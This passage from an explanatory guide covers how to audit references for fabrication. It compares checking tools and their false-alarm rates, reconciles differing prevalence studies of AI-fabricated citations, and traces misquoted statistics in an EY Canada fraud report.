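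Genuine references can have lower title-similarity scores than false ones. Sakai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had shortened a real title to "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural". The full title continues "language generation tasks", so the two versions are only 70% similar. Judged by title alone, this real paper would look more suspicious than the false Self-Refine reference.

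İlter's procedure doesn't compare authors when a title match reaches 85%, so it would have verified the Self-Refine reference if the title had been correct, even with the wrong authors. The count of 13 fabricated references could therefore be too low. An auditor can fix this by comparing authors for every reference, but misspelled names and incomplete records would then cause more false alarms.

### Authors, the open web and the final decision

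İlter searched again for the 326 references that the program had classed as partial matches, not found or identifier mismatches, and compared the surnames of the first three authors in the closest record with those in the reference. A similar title with different authors suggests a chimeric reference, but when the authors match and the title differs, they have often renamed the paper. The comparison identified only two of the nine chimeric references, mainly because searching for the altered titles often didn't find the real paper. İlter had to read the entries to find the others.

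*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla and Lee, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a checker that scores titles, authors and venues together. The few fabricated references the checker missed closely resembled a single real paper.

The next step is to search the open web, but a mention of the title there does not prove that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper, which other papers had cited but which does not exist. Zhao and colleagues, who could not check millions of references by hand, accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited it. This rule accepts real works that the indexes lack, but also false references that authors have copied from one another. An auditor judging a single reference should look for the work itself, or for a record from someone who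 holds or published it, such as a library or journal.

A journal's own archive can often show whether a cited article exists. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, could not find two recent articles a colleague had asked for. When she opened the journal issues cited, she found different articles. She then checked the full reference list of the paper that cited them and concluded that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The author later supplied a replacement list of 21 references, but Retraction Watch could verify only four, so a corrected bibliography needs the same check as the original.

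Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, set out a similar order for checking by hand: first the link or DOI, then a web search, then the cited journal's archive. They could not reach a verdict on 13 of the 100 publications they examined. Some of the 13 cited articles supposedly published in regional, non-English journals, and others contained mistakes that a person could plausibly have made.

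Auditors also need a rule for when errors in a reference make it count as false. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) treated a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, even if the journal was wrong. Sakai and colleagues called a reference false if they found no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source. İlter counted a changed title or author's name as a metadata error if the reference still pointed to one identifiable work.

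Reviewers sometimes classify the same citation differently. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently classified citations from five models and agreed on 81% before discussing the rest. They counted every article they could not retrieve as fabricated, which İlter's rules would not allow.

İlter's verdicts also deserve some caution, because an AI assistant helped prepare them and nobody besides İlter, who reviewed them, checked them independently. İlter searched individually for 46 of the 326 references and judged the other 280 from the closest record, the entry itself and general knowledge of the literature. This is reasonable when the title and authors nearly match, but an accusation against a named author should rest on a separate search.

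### Real references that look false

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes. The following evidence helps distinguish these from fabricated references.

| Type of reference | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Metadata error | The remaining details point to one real work |
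| Real work missing from indexes | A publisher, journal archive, university or library has it |
| Dead link | An archived copy exists, or the work has moved to another address |
| Web page, report or dataset | The organisation that issued it has a page or file that matches |
| Entry damaged in extraction | The printed page or source file has a correct reference |
| Chimeric reference | Details belong to different works or to nobody, and no work matches the whole |
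| Reference with no traceable parts | The journal issue contains something else, and searches for the title and authors find nothing |

A wrong identifier is weak evidence that a source was fabricated. İlter's program found 41 real works cited with faulty identifiers, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. Two works had codes that the publisher ACM displays as DOIs but never registered, so the citing authors had copied them correctly.

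Mistakes in authors' names can have innocent explanations too. One reference credited "Jo, A." with a real Nature feature by Chris Stokel-Walker and Richard Van Noorden. İlter noticed that the name resembled the credit for the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, and concluded that faulty automatic records had probably caused the error.

An auditor can tell little from a dead link about whether a source ever existed. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a 2019 OpenAI paper on safe exploration. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar listed it without its first author and with an expired link, but OpenAI still hosted the paper at another address. For an ordinary web page, an archived copy may be the only remaining proof that it existed. If there isn't one, the auditor should record the page as unavailable.

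### How the checking software differs

GPTZero's Hallucination Check first separates references it can look up from those it can't, such as private letters. According to Shmatko and Esau, it then searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic services and the web for the closest sources. It compares up to six details: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI. It uses a language model as well as comparing spelling, so it can match the two titles of the first Harry Potter book.

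Fixed rules then put each citation into one of five classes:

- "Exist" usually means that the title and authors match. If there are no authors to compare, a matching title and a matching link or DOI are enough.
- "Exist with minor issues" covers real sources with a smaller fault, such as the wrong year.
- "Fake" applies if either the title or the authors do not match. It also applies if the authors match only weakly and the identifier is wrong, or if they match weakly, there is no identifier to compare and the journal is wrong. A citation that consists only of a broken link is "fake" as well.
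- "Unknown" covers sources that the software cannot check, such as unpublished notes.
- "Unsure" covers everything else.

Under these rules, a citation can be "fake" even if the cited work exists. Read literally, they would make the "Jo, A." reference fake, although İlter found the article and classed the fault as a metadata error. A link to a government page that later disappeared would also be fake if the author gave no other details. Shmatko and Esau accept that a flag doesn't guarantee that AI invented the citation, and the product shows users more cautious wording than these internal labels. Anyone who publishes a count of "fake" citations should still say which rule each one broke.

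Researchers have also released free tools with public code. Badalova and Mayr compared five of them, and the table combines their comparison with the developers' descriptions.

| Tool | What it accepts | Where it looks | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | arXiv papers, PDFs, source and bibliography files, plain text | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology, then the web for suspicious cases | Title, authors, year, venue, identifiers, links |
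| CheckIfExist | PDF and Word files, bibliography entries, plain text | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | Title, authors, journal, year, DOI |
| Hallucinator | PDFs | 13 sources, including computing and medical databases and US legislation | Title, authors, identifiers |
| HalluCiteChecker | PDFs | Stored copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Title |
| HalRef | PDFs in the ACL conference format, bibliography files | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | Title, authors, year, agreement between databases |

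The choice of databases limits what each tool can audit. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) runs offline on a laptop so that reviewers do not have to upload confidential manuscripts. It compares only titles because authors' names and journal names are often shortened. The tool suits computational linguistics, where its three databases cover much of the literature. If the consulting firm had cited a genuine article from an education journal, the tool would probably have flagged it.

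CheckIfExist gives more weight to authors. When a title matches well but the authors don't, the tool subtracts half the shortfall in the author score from the title score (Abbonato, 2026). A perfect title with half the authors right therefore scores 75 (100 − 0.5 × 50), before further deductions for specific problems. For doubtful references, the tool compares author lists across its three databases. In the published outline of the program, an author must appear in all three to count as confirmed, so a gap in one database could make a real author look suspect.

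RefChecker flags a reference for closer inspection if no database has it, its identifier belongs to another work, its link fails, or it lists three or more authors and fewer than 60% of them are right. The author test should catch the Self-Refine example. A language model then searches the web and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker to scan papers from four leading conferences, and one scan cost about four cents per paper. They counted non-existent works and references with substantially wrong authors, so their totals can include real works. They did not count differences in year or venue.

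Kleber (2026), in *Fictional Bibliographies*, describes a simpler tool, Hallucinator, which Gianluca Stringhini of Boston University built after seeing many fabricated references in submissions to a security conference he was helping to run. It looks for direct matches, with a small allowance for typing errors, and does not use machine learning. A reviewer then examines whatever it flags.

Badalova and Mayr found that all five tools wrongly flagged real references, and they recommend checking any flag by hand against the DOI, title, authors and venue. The chairs of ACL 2026 used a similar check before rejecting papers. According to ACL's statement on the rejections, an automated system found possible problems and human experts then reviewed every flagged citation.

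### What a fair audit record contains

A label such as "fake" or "not found" gives the accused author nothing specific to answer. The auditor should record what the reference looked like in the document, which searches finished, what they found and who made the decision. For the invented footnote about rural schools, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference as printed | L. Harrow and M. Osei, "Attendance Incentives in Rural Schools", *Journal of Rural Schooling*, volume 31, issue 2 (2019), pages 114–131 |
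| How the auditor read it | Extracted from the PDF, then compared with the printed page |
| Identifier | None given |
| Searches, with dates | Crossref, OpenAlex and the open web: completed, no matching work. Semantic Scholar: request failed, not checked |
| Closest record | "Attendance Incentives in Urban Schools": title 92% similar, but different authors and journal |
| Other evidence | The journal's contents page lists another article on pages 114–131. Harrow and Osei both say that they have never published together |
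| Verdict and confidence | Fabricated reference, high confidence |
| Not established | Who or what invented it, and whether the statement about attendance is true |
| Decided by | Names of the auditor and of a second reader, with the date |

The failed request to Semantic Scholar does not weaken this verdict much, because the journal and the two supposed authors provide direct evidence. If the auditor had only the failed request and two empty searches, the verdict should be "unresolved".

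Auditors should also report unresolved references in their totals. İlter could not settle four cases and reported the fabrication rate both excluding them (0.14%) and counting all four as fabricated (0.19%). İlter also archived the database responses, so another auditor can repeat the analysis on the same evidence even after an index changes or a page disappears.

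## How often reference checks are wrong

İlter (2026) reported in January, in *The 17% Gap*, that a checking program could not find the cited work for 939 of the 5,514 citations (17.0%) in 50 survey papers about AI. İlter called these citations phantoms and argued that the true rate could be nearer 27%, since some of the citations the program had failed to classify were probably phantoms too. İlter's re-audit, published in November, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones (0.14%). None of the 13 was among the original 939.

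### How one program raised 939 false alarms

For the re-audit, İlter traced each of the 939 phantoms back to the papers' source files. The new program verified 652 as references to real works. Another 208 matched nothing in the bibliographies and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the first program had mistaken for citations. Another 42 were web pages and similar material, real works with a wrong identifier, or references that the new program could not finish checking. İlter reviewed the remaining 37 by hand and judged none of them fabricated.

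Most of the errors came from extracting text from PDFs. The first program recognised the start of a DOI and then accepted any letters, dots and slashes that followed. When extraction lost the space after a DOI, the program added the next word to it and recorded the combined string as a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 phantom identifiers in this group, 116 had extra text attached, 33 were DOIs that extraction had cut short, and five looked like complete arXiv identifiers.

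The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contained a third of all the references (3,079) and nine of the 13 fabrications. İlter could not match the other four fabrications to anything in the first dataset. So the program was wrong about every reference it called a phantom, and it missed all 13 fabrications.

The January paper itself gave reason to doubt its findings. İlter attributed 737 of the 939 phantom references to text damaged in extraction and described them as real papers, but still counted them in the headline rate. Without them, the rate would have been 3.7%. İlter also gave the study period as 16 months and interpreted the flat trend across it as a stable "equilibrium of decay", but the papers dated from a period of four and a half months.

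Checking a random sample of 20 of the 939 phantoms by hand would have exposed the problem, because all 20 would have turned out to be false alarms. If 14% of the flags had been correct, a run of 20 wrong ones would happen only about 5% of the time, so the share of fabricated citations was very unlikely to be above 14% of 17%, or 2.4%. İlter now recommends that auditors do such a check before they publish a rate, and that they report extraction failures separately. The correction began with a question from a reader, Rafał Wrona, which İlter could answer because the original data and code were in a public archive.

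### Five checkers on the same references

Tools that other people have built and released make mistakes similar to those of İlter's first program, which was one researcher's code. Badalova and Mayr ran the five free checkers described in the previous section on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. The table gives their counts and the rates calculated from them.

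| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 51% | 3% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 6% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 39% | 12% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 75% | 27% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 28% | 45% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef did worst, and was no better than picking references at random, since 31% of the references it flagged were problematic, compared with 32% of all references in the test.

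The precision column overstates how precise the tools would be in ordinary use, because so many of the test references were bad. If Hallucinator, which had the highest precision, had the same error rates on 10,000 references of which 14 were fabricated (about the rate İlter found), it would catch 12 of the 14 and wrongly flag about 3,900 others. Only about 0.3% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is a little harsh, because Badalova and Mayr counted wrong titles, authors, venues and DOIs as problems as well as non-existent works, and such errors are more common than fabrications. But even if 2% of references had a problem of some kind, only about 4% of Hallucinator's flags would be correct.

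The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 28% of the 71 sound references, but its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 19% to 40%. The results also depend on how each tool was set up. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to PDF extraction, gaps in databases, limits on automated requests and extra components that users must configure correctly. A tool that reports every small mismatch will also score badly in this test, even if its most serious warnings are reliable.

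Checkers can do much better than this when their databases cover the works cited. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 citations from computational linguistics conference papers and flagged 4,104, so they wrongly flagged at most 0.55%. They checked only citations that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, and they compared those with full lists of what ACL and arXiv had published, which an auditor of consulting reports doesn't have.

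### How many flags survive a human check

Several auditors have published both the number of items that their software flagged and the number that a person later confirmed.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| İlter, January 2026 | Citations | 939 | 0 | 0% |
| İlter, November 2026 | References | 326 | 13 | 4% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | References | 464 | 30 | 6% |
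| Sakai and colleagues | Papers | 2,950 | 295 | 10% |
| GPTZero, ICLR submissions | Papers | 90 | 50 | 56% |

The checks look more accurate when results are counted by paper rather than by reference. A paper with five flags counts as confirmed even if only one flag is right, but a count by reference would include the other four as false alarms.

*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education papers, shows where false alarms come from even when the auditors have good data. Of its 464 candidates, 225 had a title that matched a real publication but authors who did not seem to match. The other 239 named a computing education venue but had no matching title in Semantic Scholar. The 225 were left after people had screened 1,278 automatic flags. The 30 confirmed cases are about 2% of all the automatic flags.

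Two of the researchers classified 828 of those author mismatches in detail. The most common cause, with 229 cases, was an error in the publisher's electronic record of a reference that was correct on the printed page. One record had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". Someone who checked only the electronic records and not the PDFs would have blamed the authors for these errors.

Sakai and colleagues found that papers with more flagged citations were more likely to contain a false reference. False references appeared in about 5% of papers with one flag, 14% of those with two, 41% with three and 61% with four, and in all ten papers with nine or more. A badly extracted line or a gap in a database tends to produce a single false alarm, and several false alarms in the same paper are unusual.

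Sakai and colleagues found a false reference in 10% of all flagged papers. The share was 77% among papers with four or more flags, but checking only those would have found 59 of the 295 affected papers. Two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so an auditor who wants to find most of the cases has to check many false alarms.

### What "more than 99% accurate" measures

In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues ran GPTZero's checker on 300 papers under review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It flagged 90 papers as having at least one citation that seemed not to exist online, and human checks confirmed a fabricated citation in 50 of them. The other 40 may contain errors, but GPTZero's staff confirmed no fabricated citations in them. If the software missed no fabrications, it flagged 40 of the 250 papers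 without a confirmed one, a false positive rate of 16%.

The company has also said that its checker is more than 99% accurate, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Esau and colleagues claim more narrowly that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. They add that its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate, because it flags anything it can't verify online. The 99% therefore seems to be the share of flawed citations the tool catches, so an author can't use it to judge whether a flag on their paper is likely to be right.

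Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all items that a test classifies correctly, is a poor measure for rare faults. A program that flagged nothing would have been 99.86% accurate on İlter's 9,012 references, because only 13 were fabricated. GPTZero's checker could also be more than 99% accurate in this sense and still raise many false alarms. If the 300 ICLR papers had 40 references each, and the 40 papers without a confirmed fabrication had two wrong flags each, the checker would have made 80 mistakes in 12,000 references, for an accuracy of 99.3%.

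The catch rate is hard to verify from GPTZero's investigations because its staff check the citations that the software flags, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. To measure misses, they would have to check a sample of the citations that the software passed, or plant known fabrications and count how many it caught. The first method is slow with real papers because, at İlter's rate, a person would need to check about 700 references to find one fabrication. Planting fabrications is faster, but they have to resemble the ones that authors submit.

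### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Errors in checking matter less if auditors remove them by hand or adjust for them in their calculations. Five large studies did so in different ways, and their results vary widely.

The largest study, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined 2.47 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. The Decoder reported that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers. Zhao and colleagues covered a similar number of papers from four archives. The other three studies covered computing conferences: Sakai and colleagues' work on linguistics, *Phantom References* by Russinovich and colleagues, and GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS 2025, described by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*.

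| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | References whose identifier did not match the citation and whose title was in no database | One in 458 papers in 2025 (0.2%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Titles in no database, beyond the rate before 2023 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | References to ACL or arXiv works with no match, or with at least two key details wrong | 2.6% of papers in 2025 |
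| Shmatko and colleagues | Citations that a person judged to be AI fabrications | 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Non-existent works and author lists that were substantially wrong | About 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers in 2025 had two or more |

Some of these figures are shares of references and others are shares of papers, which can make the same problem look very different. If each reference independently had a 0.14% chance of being fabricated, about 5% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one fabricated reference. The actual share would be lower because fabricated references cluster in certain papers.

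#### Two estimates for one archive

Topaz and Zhao both studied PubMed Central, but Zhao's estimate of the rate of fabricated references is about 27 times Topaz's. Zhao and colleagues drew a random 10% sample of its recent papers and estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to HealthDay, or one for every 195 papers. Zhao and colleagues' figure for August alone, 8,140 fabricated references, is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers.

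Topaz and colleagues probably undercounted fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr explain in their comparison of the two studies that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. That left out about 28 million of the 126 million references, and an invented work is probably less likely than a real one to have an identifier. The team also counted a reference only if its identifier led to something that didn't match and its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes how the team then used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles. They also validated results by hand. These filters should leave few false accusations but miss many fabricated references.

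Zhao and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, estimating how many references were false without deciding which ones. They first matched 95.1% of references to a known title. They then removed web pages and other non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A search of Google Scholar reduced this further. The remainder still included many real works, but its share had been stable from 2020 to late 2022, so they counted only the later increase.

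This works well if the normal error rate would have stayed the same without AI. The study reports that its sensitivity tests gave very similar results. But the increase is a small difference between two small numbers, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would add to it. For example, databases may not yet list all of the newest works that recent papers cite. The total of about 147,000 for 2025 also assumes that the trend up to August continued through December. I would be surprised if such problems explained a 27-fold gap. Most of it probably comes from what Topaz and colleagues left out, but neither study can confirm this.

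Both studies would also miss a reference with a real title and invented authors, because they checked only whether the title exists. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 of the 30 fabricated references were of this kind.

#### Two estimates for one conference

The results for NeurIPS 2025 are just as hard to reconcile. In a GPTZero scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, Shmatko and colleagues listed 100 confirmed fabrications in 51 or 53 papers (they give both numbers). Russinovich and colleagues estimated that about one paper in twenty had at least two likely fabrications. That rate would mean about 240 of 4,841 papers, more than four times the GPTZero total, even though the GPTZero count included papers with as few as one fabrication.

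This is partly because GPTZero published a list of examples rather than a full count. Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of fabricated citations but list only 100, 13 of them from a single paper. They don't report how many citations the software flagged, so readers can't work out its precision as they can for ICLR. Russinovich and colleagues counted "likely" fabrications, so some of their cases may be false alarms.

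GPTZero's own two scans also differ widely. It confirmed fabrications in 17% of the ICLR papers but only 1.1% of the NeurIPS papers. Part of the difference may be that the ICLR papers were still under review, since weak papers are more likely to contain false references. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of false references found in accepted ones, but that is well short of the 15-fold difference between the two conferences. The 300 ICLR papers may also not have been typical. If 17% of the conference's 20,000 submissions contained a fabricated citation, that would be more than 3,000 papers, whereas Esau and colleagues predicted finding hundreds in the following days.

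GPTZero also changed its definition of a fabricated citation between the scans. For ICLR, a citation did not count as fabricated if its title and authors clearly matched a real source. For NeurIPS, the definition explicitly included adding or dropping authors and guessing a first name from an initial. Even on the ICLR list, GPTZero found a real work with the cited title for at least 12 of the 50 citations and objected mainly to the listed authors. Under İlter's rules, many of these would be metadata errors.

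The studies agree much better about the direction of change. Sakai and colleagues found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.6% of papers. Topaz and colleagues found them in one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. A checker that misses most fabrications can still show a trend, as long as it misses about the same share each year.

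### Why none of the studies proves that AI was the cause

The timing is good evidence that AI is responsible for much of the increase. *Testing Our Foundations* applied the same procedure to papers from 2021 onwards, and all 30 confirmed fabrications were in papers from 2025 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of language models, with a moderate correlation of 0.44.

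This kind of evidence applies to groups of references. Suppose that 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are unmatched now. The increase accounts for 0.4 of the 1.4 points, so a randomly chosen unmatched reference has about a 29% chance of being part of the increase. Zhao and colleagues use probabilities like this.

Sakai and colleagues point to contaminated databases as another possible cause. In one of their examples, a wrong arXiv number for a real paper had spread to hundreds of later citations, and authors could have copied it from Google Scholar without using AI.

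GPTZero's counts can't establish whether AI produced the citations it flags, because Shmatko and colleagues define a fabricated citation as one that probably resulted from generative AI. They identify these citations by errors that they consider typical of AI and rare in human writing. Some of their examples strongly suggest AI, such as a paper credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others are less clear. A reference by "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the identifier is still to be updated, could be a chatbot's invention or a placeholder that an author forgot to fill in.

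Even where AI did produce the error, the author may have had a real source in mind. The NeurIPS board suggested to Goldman that authors might have given a language model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. AutoSciDACT, a paper on GPTZero's list, may be an example. Its authors told the company after publication that a mistake had occurred when they generated a reference, and they supplied the one they had meant to cite. That was a real paper with the same first author as the generated reference, but a different title, year and arXiv number.

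## Checking whether a source supports the claim

A report can pass every existence check and still mislead readers, because the writer may have altered a figure, invented a quotation or cited a real work on a different subject. Finding these faults requires a support check.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of faulty citations from published papers. One paper reported holding three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". A study it cited had only counted the focus groups in other people's research, which ranged from 1 to 96, and had recommended nothing. The researchers who did that count later examined 205 articles that cited their study and found this kind of misreading in about half. Another paper cited a study of moth pheromones as evidence about organic materials in electronics. The cause was an error in the system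 that resolves DOIs, which had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study.

AI tools that search before they answer make similar mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI models unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the works the models cited existed, but 11 to 16% of those that existed did not support the claims attached to them.

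Tay explains that the code academic search tools use to confirm their citations doesn't ensure that a cited paper supports the claim. The model may have taken the claim from a different paper in the same search, or overstated what the cited paper found.

### How often citations misled readers before AI

Medical researchers have compared citations with their sources since the 1980s. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 citations published between 1984 and 2022, before language models could have had much influence. They estimated that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. By comparison, İlter found that 0.14% of references in recent AI surveys were fabricated.

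In one of the studies, an example of a serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, that cited sources which never mentioned the condition. An example of a minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Error rates vary widely around this average, and another study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The raters' judgements seem fairly reliable. In the seven studies that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

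Accuracy does not seem to have improved in forty years. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same team, reported a much higher error rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from the method. Many studies reported how many references they checked but not how many times the papers cited each one, and the newer review estimated the missing numbers. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the old set of studies, the rate fell to 17.0%.

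These figures are only a rough guide to consulting reports, which have different authors and usually no peer review. They do show that an unsupported citation is poor evidence of AI use. If an auditor finds that one in ten citations in a report misrepresents its source, the firm has errors to correct, but doctors writing without chatbots had a similar error rate.

### How to check a claim against its source

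Suppose the consulting firm replaces its invented footnote with a real article, "Attendance Incentives in Urban Schools". The report still states that cash payments to families raise attendance in rural schools by 12 percent. The new footnote passes an existence check, so the auditor moves on to a support check:

1. Isolate the claim. The firm's sentence makes several claims at once: that the payments were in cash, that they went to families, that attendance rose by 12 percent and that this happened in rural schools. The source has to support each of them.
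2. Obtain the full source, in the version cited. The article's abstract may mention a 12 percent rise, while the results section explains that it occurred only among pupils who had often been absent.
3. Find the passage. The auditor searches for the number and the key terms, then reads the surrounding text, the tables and any discussion of limitations. For a direct quotation, the auditor searches for the exact words, allowing for translation and marked cuts.
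4. Decide whether the source supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is silent on it. Here the article partly supports the claim, because the 12 percent is real but applies to a narrower group of pupils, in cities.
5. Trace the figure back to its first appearance. If the article took the 12 percent from an earlier study, the auditor repeats the check on that study.

The last step matters because a writer can accurately copy a figure from an article that misreported it. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of medical citations are to a work that was itself citing another source, and many researchers count these as errors.

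*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) automates the first step by removing attributions. It reduces "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" to the statement about exercise. This makes searching easier, but an auditor should keep the attribution as a separate claim because a writer may credit a correct figure to the wrong organisation.

Deciding whether a source partly supports a claim takes judgement. In Haan's example, a writer claims that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of heart disease, citing a source that reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies. Haan calls the claim partly supported, but another auditor could reasonably call it a misrepresentation because the source does not describe any reduction as guaranteed. Publishing the claim and the source passage side by side lets readers decide.

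### EY Canada's loyalty-fraud report

EY Canada's *Points of Attack* (2025) is a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes. GPTZero published an audit of it in May 2026. According to the business magazine Raconteur, GPTZero found that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to non-existent sources and that another four might not exist online. EY removed the report and said that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the report was not connected to work for any client.

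The 16 are best described as sources that GPTZero could not find, because the evidence varies from one to another. One is a supposed Gartner document whose title matches no Gartner publication. For at least four others, including two supposed Wired articles, the only published explanation is that the web address doesn't work, and GPTZero concedes that one of these pages may have been removed. Another links to a real TechCrunch page that lists articles by topic.

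Checking that the listed references exist would also have missed errors in the statistics, some of which EY credited to organisations that were not in the reference list. Four of these figures can be partly traced.

#### The 89% rise in fraud

On page 6, EY Canada states that loyalty fraud has increased by 89% since 2019. On page 11, it gives the period as 2018 to 2019 and credits Forter, which sells fraud prevention. Forter's *Seventh Edition Fraud Attack Index* reports an 89% increase over the previous year. Retail Customer Experience's *Loyalty programs a big target for hackers* (2019) gives the exact period, from the second quarter of 2018 to the same quarter of 2019.

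Page 11 is therefore right, but page 6 wrongly dates the start of the rise to 2019, the year it ended. A reader would think that fraud had nearly doubled in the six years before the report, but the figure covers a single year and was six years old when the report was written.

#### The 72% of programmes with fraud

EY Canada credits the 72% figure to the payments company Paystone on page 6 and to Forter on page 11. GPTZero found it on both companies' websites but thought it came from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Fraud Practice's *Loyalty Fraud* (2021) dates the survey to 2015 and says that Ipsos conducted it for Connexions Loyalty, and that 72% of loyalty programme *managers* said they had experienced fraud. EY Canada changed this to 72% of programmes in one place and 72% of merchants in another. Settling the date would require the original survey, but the figure was eight to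 ten years old when EY used it.

The figure had already appeared without its source before EY's report. *Keeping Fraud Out of the Loyalty Equation*, a 2022 blog post by the marketing agency Lacek, gives the 72% and the 89% in one sentence about Forter's 2019 report, without mentioning Ipsos.

#### The $3.1 billion in stolen points

EY Canada reports that $3.1 billion of redeemed points in the United States were fraudulent, and attributes the figure to the Loyalty Security Association in 2020. Benjuya (2019), writing on an IBM blog, had given the same figure as a worldwide estimate for airline miles, based on research by the similarly named Loyalty Fraud Prevention Association. Unless there was also an American estimate of the same size, EY applied a worldwide figure to the United States alone. Five pages later, its report puts the United States figure at about $1 billion a year, citing Forter.

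#### The $200 billion in points

EY Canada cites two sources for its claim that loyalty points are worth more than $200 billion, a Forbes article and a McKinsey report from 2022. GPTZero could find neither. But it found the McKinsey reference, word for word, in a blog post that the magazine Financial IT had published six months before EY's report, along with a similar claim about $200 billion in idle points. Someone at EY, or a chatbot searching the web, probably copied the reference from there, and the McKinsey report itself may well be invented.

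GPTZero also accuses EY of contradicting itself, but the two statements may be consistent. EY values loyalty points at $200 billion on page 4 and gives the same figure for *unredeemed* points on page 10. If up to half of all points go unredeemed, as EY claims, the page 10 figure would imply a total of at least $400 billion. However, all the points customers currently hold are unredeemed, including those they will spend next month, so the two figures could both refer to the same $200 billion.

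GPTZero treats poorly paraphrased statistics as a sign of AI. They are at most a weak sign, since people also leave out dates, places and definitions when they copy figures from one blog to another. The first three figures came from real publications, and careless copying is enough to explain how they changed.

### How well software can check support

Tracing four figures like this can take a person hours, so researchers have tried to automate checking whether a source supports a claim. Haan's program divides a source into passages of about 80 words and searches them by meaning and by exact wording. A language model then assesses whether the most relevant passages support the claim and gives a verdict with the evidence attached. Haan built the program to search whole papers because many earlier systems used only abstracts, which seldom include the limits of a finding.

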